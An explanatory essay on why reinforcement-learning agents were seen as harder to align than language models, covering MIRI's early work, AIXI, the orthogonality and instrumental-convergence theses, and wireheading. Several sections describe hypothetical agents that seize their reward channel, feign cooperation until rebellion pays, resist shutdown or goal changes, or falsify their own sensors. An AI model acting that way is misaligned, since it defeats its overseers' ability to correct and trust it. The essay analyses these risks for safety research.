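# Why reinforcement-learning agents were thought harder to align than language models

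## Reinforcement learning, language models and the early work of MIRI

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers or users intend. For most of the 2010s, people who worried about this problem wrote about agents that maximise a score, a reward, or some measure of how good the world is. Such an agent would reflect human values only as far as somebody could write them down or devise a way for the agent to learn them. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are language models, which are first trained to predict text that people wrote. From 2019 on, several researchers argued that this training makes a language model easier to align than an agent that learns from reward alone. Others replied that the advantage is shallow, or that later training gradually removes it.

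### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training by trial and error. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, quotes the standard textbook's definition of RL as learning to map situations to actions "so as to maximize a numerical reward signal". Training runs in a loop. The agent observes its situation and takes an action, the environment changes, and a rule called the reward function returns a number, the reward. The learning algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to high reward become more likely, and the loop repeats, often millions of times.

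A simulated mouse stands at a fork in a maze, with food down the right-hand passage. Its designer sets a reward of 1 for reaching the food and 0 for reaching the dead end. The network that controls the mouse starts with random settings, so at first the mouse turns right about half the time. When it turns right, it receives the reward and the algorithm raises the chance of a right turn, say from 50 to 52 per cent. After a few hundred trials the mouse almost always turns right. In a bigger maze the food may be many steps beyond the turn that mattered, so the algorithm usually tries to maximise a discounted sum of rewards, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where γ is slightly below 1 so that distant rewards count for less. The designer never shows the mouse a correct route, so everything the designer has to convey about the task must be conveyed through the reward rule.

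Some reinforcement-learning algorithms change the probabilities of actions directly, as with the mouse. Others learn to estimate how much future reward each action will bring and pick the action with the highest estimate. Some of these also learn a model of the environment and use it to search for a plan that brings reward. Whether a trained agent pursues reward at all depends partly on which of these methods produced it.

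A pure RL agent starts from random settings and learns its behaviour from reward alone, without first imitating records of what humans do. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, doesn't meet this definition because it learned partly from recorded human games. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, does, since it began with random play and the rules of the game. A modern chatbot is not a pure RL agent, however much RL its makers apply, because the RL begins from a network that has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

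### Learning from text

That earlier stage is pretraining. Engineers collect the writing and run it through a neural network, which at each point assigns a probability to every word that might come next. (Strictly, the units are tokens, which may be whole words or fragments.) Suppose the text reads "She filled the kettle and made a pot of tea", and the network has reached "pot of". It might give "tea" 60 per cent, "coffee" 20 and "glue" almost nothing. The training algorithm compares this forecast with the word that came next and computes a penalty, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network gave that word. For "tea" at 60 per cent the penalty is about 0.5; at 1 per cent it would be about 4.6. The algorithm then changes the network's settings slightly to lower the penalty, and does the same across billions of words. The result is a base model, which generates text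 by repeatedly drawing a word from its forecast and adding it to the text.

The text is fixed before training starts, so the network's guesses don't affect what comes next, whereas the mouse's turns decide which corridor it sees. The network also gets much denser feedback, with a correction at every word compared with the mouse's one number per trial. *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety* (Byrnes, 2019) quotes Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, as saying that learning by prediction uses "enormously more" feedback than reinforcement learning. Each correction also pulls the network towards something a person wrote, but a reward carries no such information unless its designer puts it there.

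### MIRI and its idealised agents

Much of the early writing on alignment came from one small non-profit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. For several years its staff mainly wrote and spoke about the dangers of advanced AI. According to Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that reviewed its work in 2016, the institute took its present name in 2013 and turned to technical research. MIRI spent $1.65 million in 2015, and its research team had three people that summer.

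MIRI's researchers worked mostly on mathematical idealisations, which puzzled many outsiders. Soares (2015), the institute's director, explained the reasoning in *MIRI's Approach*. He wanted to study problems that nobody could solve even if the task were far easier than it really is, for instance with unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. He compared this work to the history of computer chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game. In 1950 Claude Shannon described a program that would play it perfectly by searching every line of play. No computer could run that program, but engineers could use it to understand what their practical programs were approximating. Deep Blue beat the world champion some four and a half decades later. Soares thought alignment still lacked an equivalent of Shannon's program.

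Reinforcement learning already had a mathematical ideal of an agent, Marcus Hutter's AIXI, which maximises expected reward in any computable environment. AIXI considers every program that could be generating its observations, discards those that the evidence contradicts, and weights the rest by simplicity, with each extra bit of program length halving the weight. It then takes the actions with the highest expected reward. No physical computer could run it. Yudkowsky (2015) called it "the perfect rolling sphere of advanced agent theory", meaning an unrealistic object that one has to understand before realistic ones make sense.

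Soares's example of a problem without even this kind of solution was how to give a Jupiter-sized computer the goal of filling the universe with as much diamond as possible. AIXI's method does not help, because AIXI can read a predicted reward from each of its hypotheses but cannot look inside a hypothesis and count the diamonds. A designer could have a supervisor press a reward button whenever the machine seems to be making diamond, but the machine would then maximise button presses. MIRI's researchers wanted an agent whose goal referred to the diamonds themselves.

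They also thought safety had to be built in from the start. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could take "some kind of powerful cognitive engine, built of arbitrary stuff" and later turn it into a friendly AI. He said it might be possible, but he would not count on it. Companies now build chatbots in roughly that order, pretraining a model first and doing most of the alignment work afterwards.

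The method had critics early on. Jacob Cannell, commenting on Soares's essay, called modern machine learning a science of approximations, in which people find out what works by experiment. He suspected that assuming unlimited computing power made the problem look harder than it was, because an agent that can predict the world without limit has to evaluate a rapidly growing number of possible futures. He suggested testing safety on weaker systems and scaling up the designs that behaved well. Soares replied that the builders of expert systems in the 1970s could have defended their ad hoc rules in the same way, before Judea Pearl and others developed a proper theory of reasoning under uncertainty. Another commenter pointed out that Pearl's methods had replaced expert systems in only a few fields, and that neural networks, with much less theory behind them, were now replacing them nearly everywhere.

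Open Philanthropy's technical advisers sided mostly with the critics. They strongly agreed that the theoretical work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within twenty years through deep learning, the training of large neural networks. The foundation still recommended a $500,000 grant, partly because MIRI had been among the first to describe the alignment problem in detail.

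### From games to text

In the mid-2010s the most striking results in AI came from agents that played games. DeepMind's programs learned dozens of Atari video games from the screen image and the score, using one algorithm for all of them, and later programs succeeded at Go. It was easy to imagine that the same method, applied in richer environments, would eventually produce general AI. Soares reports that DeepMind's founders saw four signs that the time was ripe to start work on general AI, one of which was co-founder Shane Legg's thesis on how to solve RL problems in principle. Language looked much further off, and in 2015 Soares judged natural-language processing nowhere near solved in practice. LeCun was among those who disagreed with the emphasis on reinforcement learning. He compared intelligence to a cake in which learning by prediction was the cake and reinforcement learning only the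 cherry. OpenAI's GPT-2, in February 2019, made that view harder to dismiss. It wrote passable paragraphs on almost any subject and made rough attempts at translation and summary, though OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next word. GPT-3, released in 2020 and more than a hundred times larger, could often pick up a new task from a few examples in its prompt. Language models now looked like a possible route to general AI, and their main training involved no reward-seeking agent.

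### What MIRI's authors had in mind

Although AIXI had a place in MIRI's work, two of the institute's staff said that their own warnings were not about RL agents. In *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, Muehlhauser and Helm (2012) discuss how hard it would be to give a vastly powerful AI the right goals. They had in mind a future AI with a utility function that assigns value to states of affairs in the world, and a footnote excludes "today's reinforcement learning agents, whose only goal is to maximize expected reward". One reason they give is that such an agent may "wirehead", or seize control of its own reward signal instead of doing its task. The other is that it may never become superintelligent, because it does not model itself and so cannot protect or improve its own hardware.

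A reward is something the agent receives, while a utility function scores the agent's model of the outside world. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the text of a talk at Google, illustrates a utility function with the enchanted broom from the film *Fantasia*. The broom's score is 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. In a footnote, Muehlhauser and Helm decline to adopt Legg's formal measure of intelligence because it is defined as performance on RL problems, and they wanted a measure that also covered goals about the world.

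One footnote is weak evidence of what a whole institute thought, and not everyone at MIRI agreed that reward maximisers would stall. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, wrote that agents built to optimise their own observations "may well be capable of attaining superintelligence", but objected that nobody was likely to be able to align one. By 2016 part of the institute had moved closer to ordinary machine learning. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues (2016), in *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, used the example of a learner rewarded according to its score in a video game. MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a talk from the same year on the same agenda, describes a robot that tries to make a sandwich while an observer rates the result. The speaker assumed that future systems would probably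 resemble current ones, only stronger, and described the 2014 agenda as agnostic about the type of system. MIRI was therefore thinking about RL agents, but not only about them.

Throughout this period, the alternatives under discussion were much the same two, an agent that maximises reward and an agent that has a utility function or learns one. The second proposal goes back to Dewey (2011), *Learning What to Value*. Muehlhauser described a version of it in April 2012, in the *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI*, in which an early AI learns human values, extrapolates them and builds a utility function from the result. Language models were not yet a candidate. Muehlhauser and Helm, and later Soares, also set aside AI based on the human brain and considered only software built "de novo". A network trained on human writing doesn't fit neatly into either category.

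The closest thing to a language model in these texts is a system that imitates humans. Taylor and colleagues list "robust human imitation" among their eight research topics, and the 2016 talk gives the example of a network that learns to draw the kind of picture a person would draw, while a second network tries to tell its drawings from human ones. The speaker hoped that an imitator would mostly stick to fairly normal strategies. This hope anticipates part of the later case for language models. But MIRI's researchers treated imitation as one open problem among several, and did not compare systems trained on text with systems trained on reward.

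### When the comparison with language models began

Outside MIRI, too, alignment remained largely a question about reward for the rest of the decade. *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners* (Everitt and Hutter, 2018) noted that reinforcement learning "is often criticized as being inherently unsafe and misaligned" and looked for ways to fix these problems. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) proposed learning the reward function from the user and then training the agent on it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter et al., August 2019) asked whether safe general AI would require a paradigm other than reinforcement learning.

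Byrnes, who worked on AI safety in his spare time and not at MIRI, directly contrasted learning by prediction with reinforcement learning that same month. Evan Hubinger, then at MIRI, discussed language models in 2020, and Jan Leike, by then at OpenAI, did so in 2022. Some of the clearest statements are later still and retrospective. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) appeals to the experience of people who built RL agents in the 2010s, "before LLMs [large language models] took over". That is testimony about how the agents behaved, and it would be a mistake to assume that MIRI's authors were considering the same contrast in 2012. The contrast is also of more than historical interest, because *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (Byrnes, 2025) responds to prominent researchers who again expected powerful AI to come from RL agents.

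The main texts, in order:

- 2011: Dewey, on agents that learn what to value.
- 2012: Muehlhauser and Helm, on machine ethics; Nick Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will*.
- 2014: Soares and Fallenstein, MIRI's theoretical agenda; Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.
- 2015: Soares, on MIRI's method.
- 2016: Taylor and colleagues, MIRI's machine-learning agenda.
- 2018: Everitt and Hutter, on misalignment in RL agents; Leike and colleagues, on learned reward functions.
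- 2019: Everitt and colleagues, on reward tampering; Byrnes, on learning by prediction.
- 2020 and 2022: Hubinger, then Leike, on language models.
- 2025 and 2026: Byrnes, on the return of RL agents and on imitation against reward.

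## The orthogonality thesis and the agent whose goal can be anything

Reward-maximising machines would be less worrying if intelligence led to good values. Armstrong (2013), in *General Purpose Intelligence*, found that surprisingly many people believe it does. He cites Kornai, whose starting point for machine morality was the philosopher Alan Gewirth's argument that every agent must respect the freedom and well-being of all others. He also cites Waser, who thought that any AI meeting some mild starting conditions would move towards certain moral systems. If they were right, engineers could concentrate on making a machine intelligent, and good goals would follow.

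### Bostrom's thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) named the opposite view the orthogonality thesis. It holds that an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal that it pursues for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it is. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the perpendicular, or orthogonal, axes of a graph on which nearly every point represents a possible agent. These include a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on a Philippine island, and one whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi.

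Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, and much of his argument depends on this narrow sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains normally, except when they will fall on a Tuesday. This man would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner. Similarly, Bostrom argues that even if there are moral facts that would move any fully rational being who understood them, a machine might lack the faculty needed to understand them and still plan better than any human.

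Bostrom allows for some exceptions to the thesis. A very simple system can't hold very complicated goals in its memory, and a mind that could rewrite itself and urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. He adds in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligence a particular goal, whether an arbitrary one or one that respects humans.

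The older view still has defenders. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, a forum post, argues that a machine able to work out mathematical truths should also be able to work out moral ones, though neither kind describes the physical world. It compares the stock example of a brilliant paperclip maximiser to a brilliant creationist. A brilliant creationist is easy to imagine, but a machine that reasons well in general should still discover that evolution is true.

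Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky's own account of the idea, distinguishes strange goals from false beliefs. A machine that believed 2 + 2 = 5 would make bad predictions and therefore bad plans. A machine that preferred paperclips to human lives would not be making that kind of mistake, because it could correctly answer the factual question of how many paperclips a plan would produce. It might even predict perfectly what humans would say about right and wrong. The disagreement is therefore about whether knowing what is right can change the behaviour of an agent whose decision rule doesn't use that knowledge.

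### One planner, any reward

AIXI, the ideal reward maximiser, follows a rule of this kind. Hutter (2007), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, divides its life into cycles of action, observation and reward. In a simplified form, close to the one Dewey used in 2011, its rule for cycle k is:

aₖ = argmaxₐ Σₕ P(h | past, a) × (rₖ + rₖ₊₁ + … + rₘ)

Here aₖ is the action the agent takes, and a is any action it could take. The "past" is everything it has done and received so far. Each h is one possible future, from the present cycle k to the last cycle of the agent's life, m. P(h | past, a) is the probability of that future if the agent takes action a now and continues to choose well afterwards. The terms rₖ to rₘ are the rewards it would receive in that future. The agent multiplies each future's total reward by its probability and adds up the results (Σₕ) to get the expected reward for action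 a. "Argmax" means that the agent takes the action with the highest expected reward.

P contains all of AIXI's knowledge of the world, and the rewards determine everything it aims at. The rule doesn't restrict what the rewards are for. Hutter saw this as a means of control, since humans would eventually supply the rewards and so "dictate what is good and what is wrong". But AIXI would pursue a mistaken or malicious reward just as hard as a good one.

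A gardening robot illustrates the separation. A locked shed contains a hose and a can of weedkiller, and the robot can either fetch the key, which always opens the shed, or force the door, which works half the time. If the shed opens, the robot can water the seedlings, which then survive with probability 0.9, or spray them with weedkiller, in which case they survive with probability 0.1. If the shed stays shut, they survive with probability 0.5. These probabilities make up the robot's world model. Its planner calculates the expected reward of every plan and picks the plan with the highest. One engineer installs a reward table that gives 1 for living seedlings and 0 for dead ones, and another engineer swaps the two rewards.

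| Plan | Chance that the seedlings live | Expected reward, 1 for living | Expected reward, 1 for dead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fetch key, water | 0.9 | **0.9** | 0.1 |
| Force door, water | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Force door, spray | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Fetch key, spray | 0.1 | 0.1 | **0.9** |

The 0.7 for forcing the door and watering comes from 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5. The robot fetches the key with either table, then waters the seedlings with the first and kills them with the second. In both cases it achieves an expected reward of 0.9, the best available, and relies on the same accurate knowledge of gardening.

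AIXI can only pursue rewards that reach it through its inputs. This limit underlies both Soares's diamond problem and the worry about wireheading. Arbital acknowledges the limit but does not count it against the orthogonality thesis, which requires only that some possible design exists for each goal. The thesis was never specifically about reinforcement learning (RL), and Bostrom's argument does not depend on it. RL made the thesis easy to picture because it turned the goal into a single number from outside the agent, which an engineer could change without changing anything else.

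### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong, a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, defended the thesis in detail, but began by conceding that it is false if "taken literally". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, like the goal of being much less efficient, and it is hard to see how an agent with that goal would have become intelligent. Others are so complicated that describing them would take five planets' worth of material. He set both kinds aside and argued that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any other goal.

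Armstrong starts with idealised agents that have no practical limits. A designer can turn any measurable goal into a reward signal, and AIXI will then pursue it as well as any agent could. Since nobody can build AIXI, he imagines asking an AIXI-like agent to design the best physically possible machine for the same goal. If it could succeed, such a machine can exist, even though the agent that designed it cannot. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to hold that there is some goal that no pattern of rewards, course of evolution or society working for a million years could instil in an efficient agent.

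Armstrong next considers machines of roughly human ability that people might build. Human motives already range from those of saints to those of serial killers, and he thinks engineers who could build a human-level AI could give it any of them. To extend the range beyond human motives, he points out that a person with a gun to their head will work hard and cleverly at almost any task. A designer could build a similar threat into a machine. A simple component would measure progress towards some goal and, whenever progress stopped, would punish or erase an intelligent component that valued its own survival. The intelligent component would then put its full ability into a goal it had no interest in.

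Armstrong thinks the thesis is most vulnerable for superhuman machines, because the process that produces them, such as repeated self-improvement, might lead to only some of the possible goals. The strongest opposing claim is that all superhuman machines would converge on a small set of goals. He replies that a builder with a goal outside that set would foresee this and use every available method to prevent it. He also imagines an oracle, a superintelligence that only answers questions, and does so accurately. Someone could connect it to a human-level AI with any goal. The AI would ask the oracle what each possible action would lead to and choose the best, so the pair would be a superintelligent agent with that goal. Anyone who denies the thesis must therefore deny that an oracle is possible.

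The argument is very strong for ideal agents, because their decision rule leaves the goal open, but it gets weaker as it gets closer to real machines. The oracle argument assumes that superhuman prediction can exist without goals that would interfere with it, and someone who thinks that intelligence shapes goals would dispute that assumption. Armstrong accepts that he has not proved the thesis for agents that people could build. In *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) examined four lines of criticism, including moral realism and the messiness of human motivation. He found them far from conclusive, but still regarded the theory as tentative.

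### Instrumental convergence

The orthogonality thesis alone doesn't imply that an agent with a strange goal is dangerous. A superintelligence whose only goal was to calculate the decimals of pi might sit in one building and do so harmlessly. To argue that such an agent would be dangerous, Bostrom needs a further claim, which he calls the instrumental convergence thesis. Certain means are useful for a very wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. The two gardening robots are a small example, since they had opposite goals but both began by fetching the key.

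Bostrom discusses five such means. An agent can keep working towards its goal if it continues to exist, so it has a reason to avoid being switched off. It also has a reason to stop anyone from changing its goal, because its future self would then work towards something else. Greater intelligence, better technology and more resources would usually help too. The pi calculator could compute more digits with more computers. Even without any hostility towards people, it might regard them as a threat, since they could switch it off, and as a source of useful matter. An agent with a modest goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could also keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as it didn't have to give up anything it valued more.

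There are exceptions here as well. An agent with access to good advice may have little use for more intelligence, and Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. An agent with equally powerful rivals may lose more than it gains by expanding. The argument also assumes an agent that plans for a goal some way in the future, so it doesn't apply to the simulated mouse that learned to turn right, which has no plan that could involve its power supply.

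The danger depends on both the orthogonality thesis and the instrumental convergence thesis. If every superintelligence had good final goals, it would seek resources for good ends. If strange goals gave an agent no reason to seek power, most agents with such goals would do little harm. Together, the theses imply that an agent could be highly intelligent, indifferent to people and motivated to push them aside. Good behaviour would not rule this out. Bostrom warns that an agent whose goal is to calculate the decimals of pi might cooperate with people while that served its goal, then turn on them once it expected to calculate more decimals without them.

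### From possible goals to probable ones

The orthogonality thesis requires only that an agent with any given goal could exist. It doesn't establish how likely anyone is to build one. A common argument is that an AI's goal will almost certainly be incompatible with human welfare, because only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with it. This treats making an AI as something like a random draw. Suppose that ten of a thousand possible goals were good, and that a training method produced one of those ten 90 per cent of the time. A random draw would do so 1 per cent of the time, and the orthogonality thesis would be equally true in both cases.

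The thesis's defenders generally recognised this. Arbital explains that orthogonality implies nothing about which AIs researchers will want to build. Armstrong observed that a specific team with specific aims would build the first real AIs, probably by methods that focus on a narrow region of possible goals. For such a team, he wrote, the thesis was mainly a warning that intelligence alone would not guarantee good goals. But the debate's wording made it easy to adopt the stronger reading. In statistics "orthogonal" often means uncorrelated, and Armstrong's fallback version, that high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's goals, can sound like a claim about probability.

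At one point Bostrom claimed more than possibility. He wrote that a superintelligence interested only in pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that valued human welfare. His paper offers little argument for this, but it was a reasonable guess if designers had to write the goal down, since a short program can define the decimals of pi but nobody knows how to define human welfare.

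A defender can reply that the thesis was only one premise of the case for danger. Arbital uses it to support two conclusions: that a good AI is possible, and that if designers get its goal wrong, the AI "will not automatically decide to be nice instead". The case also needs premises about how often designers would get the goal wrong and how much harm a small error would do. This reply is right about the structure of the argument, but those premises then need evidence about rewards and training, because the number of bad goals alone cannot support them.

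### The cost of keeping goals and abilities apart

Critics have also questioned whether real learning systems keep goals and abilities separate. *Orthogonality is expensive* distinguishes the ability to design an AI for any goal from an AI's ability to switch goals while it runs. The gardening robot can switch because its world model, planner and reward table are separate parts. Many RL agents, like the simulated mouse, don't have these separate parts. If a robot were trained in the same way as the mouse, but to keep seedlings alive, it would learn to fetch the key and pick up the hose, and might never learn what weedkiller does. If an engineer then reversed the rewards, the robot would perform badly at the new goal until it had trained again.

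Engineers accept this inflexibility because it saves much computation. Planning from scratch at every step is slow, and a system that could serve any goal would have to learn and store facts that are useless for the goal it has. The essay concludes that full separation is neither normal nor ideal, and that both human brains and large neural networks are only partly modular. A commenter objected that the thesis is about which agents are possible, and the objection seems correct. The engineer with the reversed table could train a second robot from scratch, and it would become just as good at killing seedlings. The essay does undermine the idea that a finished intelligence can take on any goal without retraining.

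*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a post from April 2026, accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser could exist but denies that realistic training and competition would tend to produce one. As the machine's understanding of physics deepened, it would have to keep translating "paperclip", a rough human category, into its new concepts. It would also have to resist any change to itself that might weaken the goal. Rivals that valued intelligence and power for their own sake would have to do neither, and might win. The post concedes that a paperclip maximiser could also pursue intelligence and power as means, for as long as they are useful, and that a machine with a crude goal might win early and shut out all competition. A commenter added that ants are very successful without being very clever, so selection need not favour intelligence.

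Even if the post is right, its conclusion isn't comforting, because the machines it predicts would value their own growing intelligence and have no reason to value people. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, made a similar point in the discussion on Arbital. He thought it very likely that a paperclip maximiser could be at least half as efficient as any other agent with the same resources, but considered 99 per cent confidence far too high. If the thesis did fail, he thought it was more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips, perhaps because trainers can only properly supervise goals that concern an agent's own sense data. He thought most plausible failures of orthogonality would be bad news.

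### Where this leaves a language model

During pretraining, a language model has no reward table that an engineer could swap for another. The same training updates on the same text teach it both chemistry and how a careful chemist answers a worried customer, so its abilities and its apparent aims come from one source. The aims are only apparent because a base model will continue a nurse's letter as if it cared about the patient and a swindler's letter as if it wanted the money.

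The thesis still holds here as a claim about possibility. A developer can train a model that knows chemistry to help poisoners, and no amount of extra knowledge would guarantee that the model refused. One commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* described large pretrained models as having a limited kind of orthogonality, because they are good at pursuing any goal that would be plausible in their training data, roughly any goal a human might have. Those goals include the swindler's but hardly include filling the universe with paperclips, except in stories about machines that do so.

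The thesis is a much weaker guide to which of these aims training will tend to produce, and Bostrom's guess about which goals are easiest to build doesn't apply well to language models. Training a network on human writing probably makes it easier to get an imitation of a helpful person than a system whose only goal is to calculate pi. Bostrom considered one case in which goals and abilities would both come from a human, a digital copy of a person's brain. He thought the copy might inherit that person's motives, but warned that copying or later enhancement could corrupt them. A language model is a much looser imitation, so it is less certain to inherit human motives.

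Human text may also influence how a model pursues a goal. *Emergent morality in AI weakens the Orthogonality Thesis* argues that the gap between facts and values is a strong reason to think an agent could have any final goal, but a weak reason to think it could pursue that goal in any way. The gardening robot considers every plan open to it and rejects only those that score badly, while a model that learned gardening from people's descriptions has mostly encountered ordinary ways of doing it. Another commenter on *Orthogonality is expensive* thought chat models should be fairly easy to align with friendly human values, but expected alignment to become harder again once reinforcement learning produced agents that plan over long periods.

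## What a reward-trained agent ends up pursuing

What a trained agent wants, if it wants anything, depends on how the rewards changed its network, because training by trial and error doesn't install a reward table like the gardening robot's. One view is that the agent will want reward itself and will take over the reward signal as soon as it can. Another is that it will want something that accompanied reward during training, which may not be what its designers intended.

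### Dewey's argument

Dewey's *Learning What to Value*, written at the Singularity Institute (later MIRI), argues that in the real world, RL can only define agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, and that people don't share this goal. People can still use such an agent if they arrange for it to receive reward when it does what they want, much as an employer can use a worker who cares only about money. This works only while doing what people want is the agent's best way of getting reward. A more intelligent agent is harder to use because it will see more ways of getting reward, such as deceiving the people who hand it out or taking over the equipment that delivers it.

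Suppose an agent earns a reward of 0.5 per step by serving people. It could instead try to seize the button that delivers its reward, which takes ten steps, during which it earns nothing. If it succeeds, it earns 1 per step from then on, and if it fails, it earns nothing more. Over N steps, serving people earns 0.5N, and trying to seize the button earns p(N − 10) on average, where p is the chance of success.

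| Steps remaining | Serving people | Seizing, 40% chance | Seizing, 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 4 | 8 |
| 27 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| 100 | 50 | 36 | 72 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 396 | 792 |

If the agent has an 80 per cent chance of success, seizing is better when 0.8(N − 10) is more than 0.5N, which is true for any horizon longer than about 27 steps. If the chance is 40 per cent, seizing is never better, because its expected reward averages less than 0.4 a step however long the run, compared with 0.5 for not seizing. The agent has the same goal in both cases and people give it the same reward, so only the difference in ability changes its choice. Overseers who had watched only the weaker agent would have seen it serve them well every time.

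A discount on later rewards has much the same effect as a short horizon. If the agent expects to run for ever but discounts rewards by a factor of γ for each step of delay, an 80 per cent chance of success makes rebellion worthwhile only when γ is above about 0.954. The overseers could also raise the reward for service to 0.8 a step. The stronger agent would then have no reason to rebel, but the overseers would have less room to reward excellent work more than adequate work.

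Dewey's remedy was to change what the agent maximises. He replaced the sum of rewards in AIXI's rule with a utility function U, which scores a whole history of actions and observations:

aₖ = argmaxₐ Σₕ P(h | past, a) × U(h)

As before, h is a possible future and P is its probability. U(h) is the score of that future together with the past that led to it. This agent could still rewrite its own utility function to give everything the maximum score. Dewey thought it would have no motive to do so, because it judges every plan by its current utility function, and a future self with a rewritten function would probably achieve little by that standard. He thought it would similarly have no motive to tamper with its sensors, because the history would contain evidence of the tampering, and a well-designed U would give little weight to what the sensors showed afterwards.

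Somebody would still have to write U. In Dewey's final version, the agent starts out unsure which utility function is right and learns from experience:

aₖ = argmaxₐ Σₕ P(h | past, a) × Σᵤ P(U | h) × U(h)

P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right utility function, given everything in h. The agent scores each future with every candidate function and weights each score by that function's probability. *Value learners & wireheading*, a forum post about this rule, uses the example of a drone that can take a sandwich to its owner's workplace or home. Say the drone is 70 per cent sure that its owner wants the sandwich at work, and that the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Flying straight to work is worth 0.7. If the drone can ask first, with a penalty of 0.1, asking is worth 0.9, so it asks. A reward maximiser would ask only if asking led to more reward. But the drone's good behaviour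 now depends on its designers correctly specifying what counts as evidence about the owner's wishes.

### Agents that control their own evidence

*Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (Ring and Orseau, 2011) examines what several idealised agents modelled on AIXI would do with a "delusion box", a device that lets an agent replace its sensor readings with any values it chooses. The RL agent would use the box to keep its reward at the maximum of 1, a pure case of wireheading. If its reward without the box averages r̄ per step, it will start using the box by the time its confidence that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), which is two-thirds when r̄ is 0.5.

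Two of the other agents also use the box. The goal-seeking agent judges success from its observations, so it shows itself the observations that count as success. The prediction-seeking agent makes its inputs trivially predictable. Only the knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the box alone, since it can learn little from inputs it has made up. The goal-seeking agent raises a difficulty for Dewey, because his utility functions also score observations. His defence works only if the utility function detects tampering and discounts the observations that follow, and the simple goal in Ring and Orseau's example does neither.

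A wireheaded agent may still be dangerous. Ring and Orseau point out that, unlike a human drug user, it would remain able to reason and receive information. They then allow the environment to alter the agent's program. An agent with a delusion box gets full reward as long as its program stays intact, so all it can gain is more time. Under some simplifying conditions, the optimal RL agent behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to survive, so it would have a reason to resist anyone who wanted to repair it or switch it off. According to the reference entry *Delusion Box*, Yudkowsky had argued earlier that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel.

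Uncertainty about values can bring back the motive to tamper. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, warned that an agent's present values can give it a reason to manipulate how it learns new ones. Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, gave a chess example. Their agent treats its reward as evidence about what it should value. It thinks there is a two-thirds chance that losing is bad, worth −1, and a one-third chance that losing is good, worth 1. A neutral position is worth 0 either way. The agent can lose on purpose and rewire its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the hypothesis that losing is good predicts a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent would become certain of that hypothesis and value the loss at 1. It therefore prefers losing and rewiring to a neutral position. Everitt and Hutter proved more generally that this kind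 of value learner gives every action the same value as a plain reward maximiser would.

Their solution restricts which actions the agent may take. Before acting, the agent forecasts both the reward its sensor will report and the reward an honest sensor would report, given its present beliefs about values. After a loss, a rewired sensor would certainly report 1, but the agent believes an honest sensor would have only a one-third chance of doing so. The forecasts differ, so the rule forbids the action. If the agent loses without creating such a mismatch, it expects ⅔ × (−1) + ⅓ × 1 = −⅓, which is worse than the neutral position. Everitt and Hutter also tested the rule in a toy world of twenty states. The plain RL agent always chose a state in which its sensor falsely reported the highest reward. Under most settings, the rule left the restricted agent only states with an honest sensor.

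The proof covers an agent that takes one action and receives one reward. It also requires the two forecasts to agree whenever the sensor is accurate, and Everitt and Hutter left open how to guarantee that in a realistic agent. They showed that a designer can remove the incentive to wirehead without listing every way an agent could do so, but that the uncertainty Dewey proposed is not enough by itself.

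### Turner's objection

All these agents choose their actions by calculating expected reward or utility, because their inventors defined them that way. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that training with rewards does not usually produce such an agent. He calls an agent a "reward optimiser" if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing its task to completing the task without getting reward. He argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led up to it during training.

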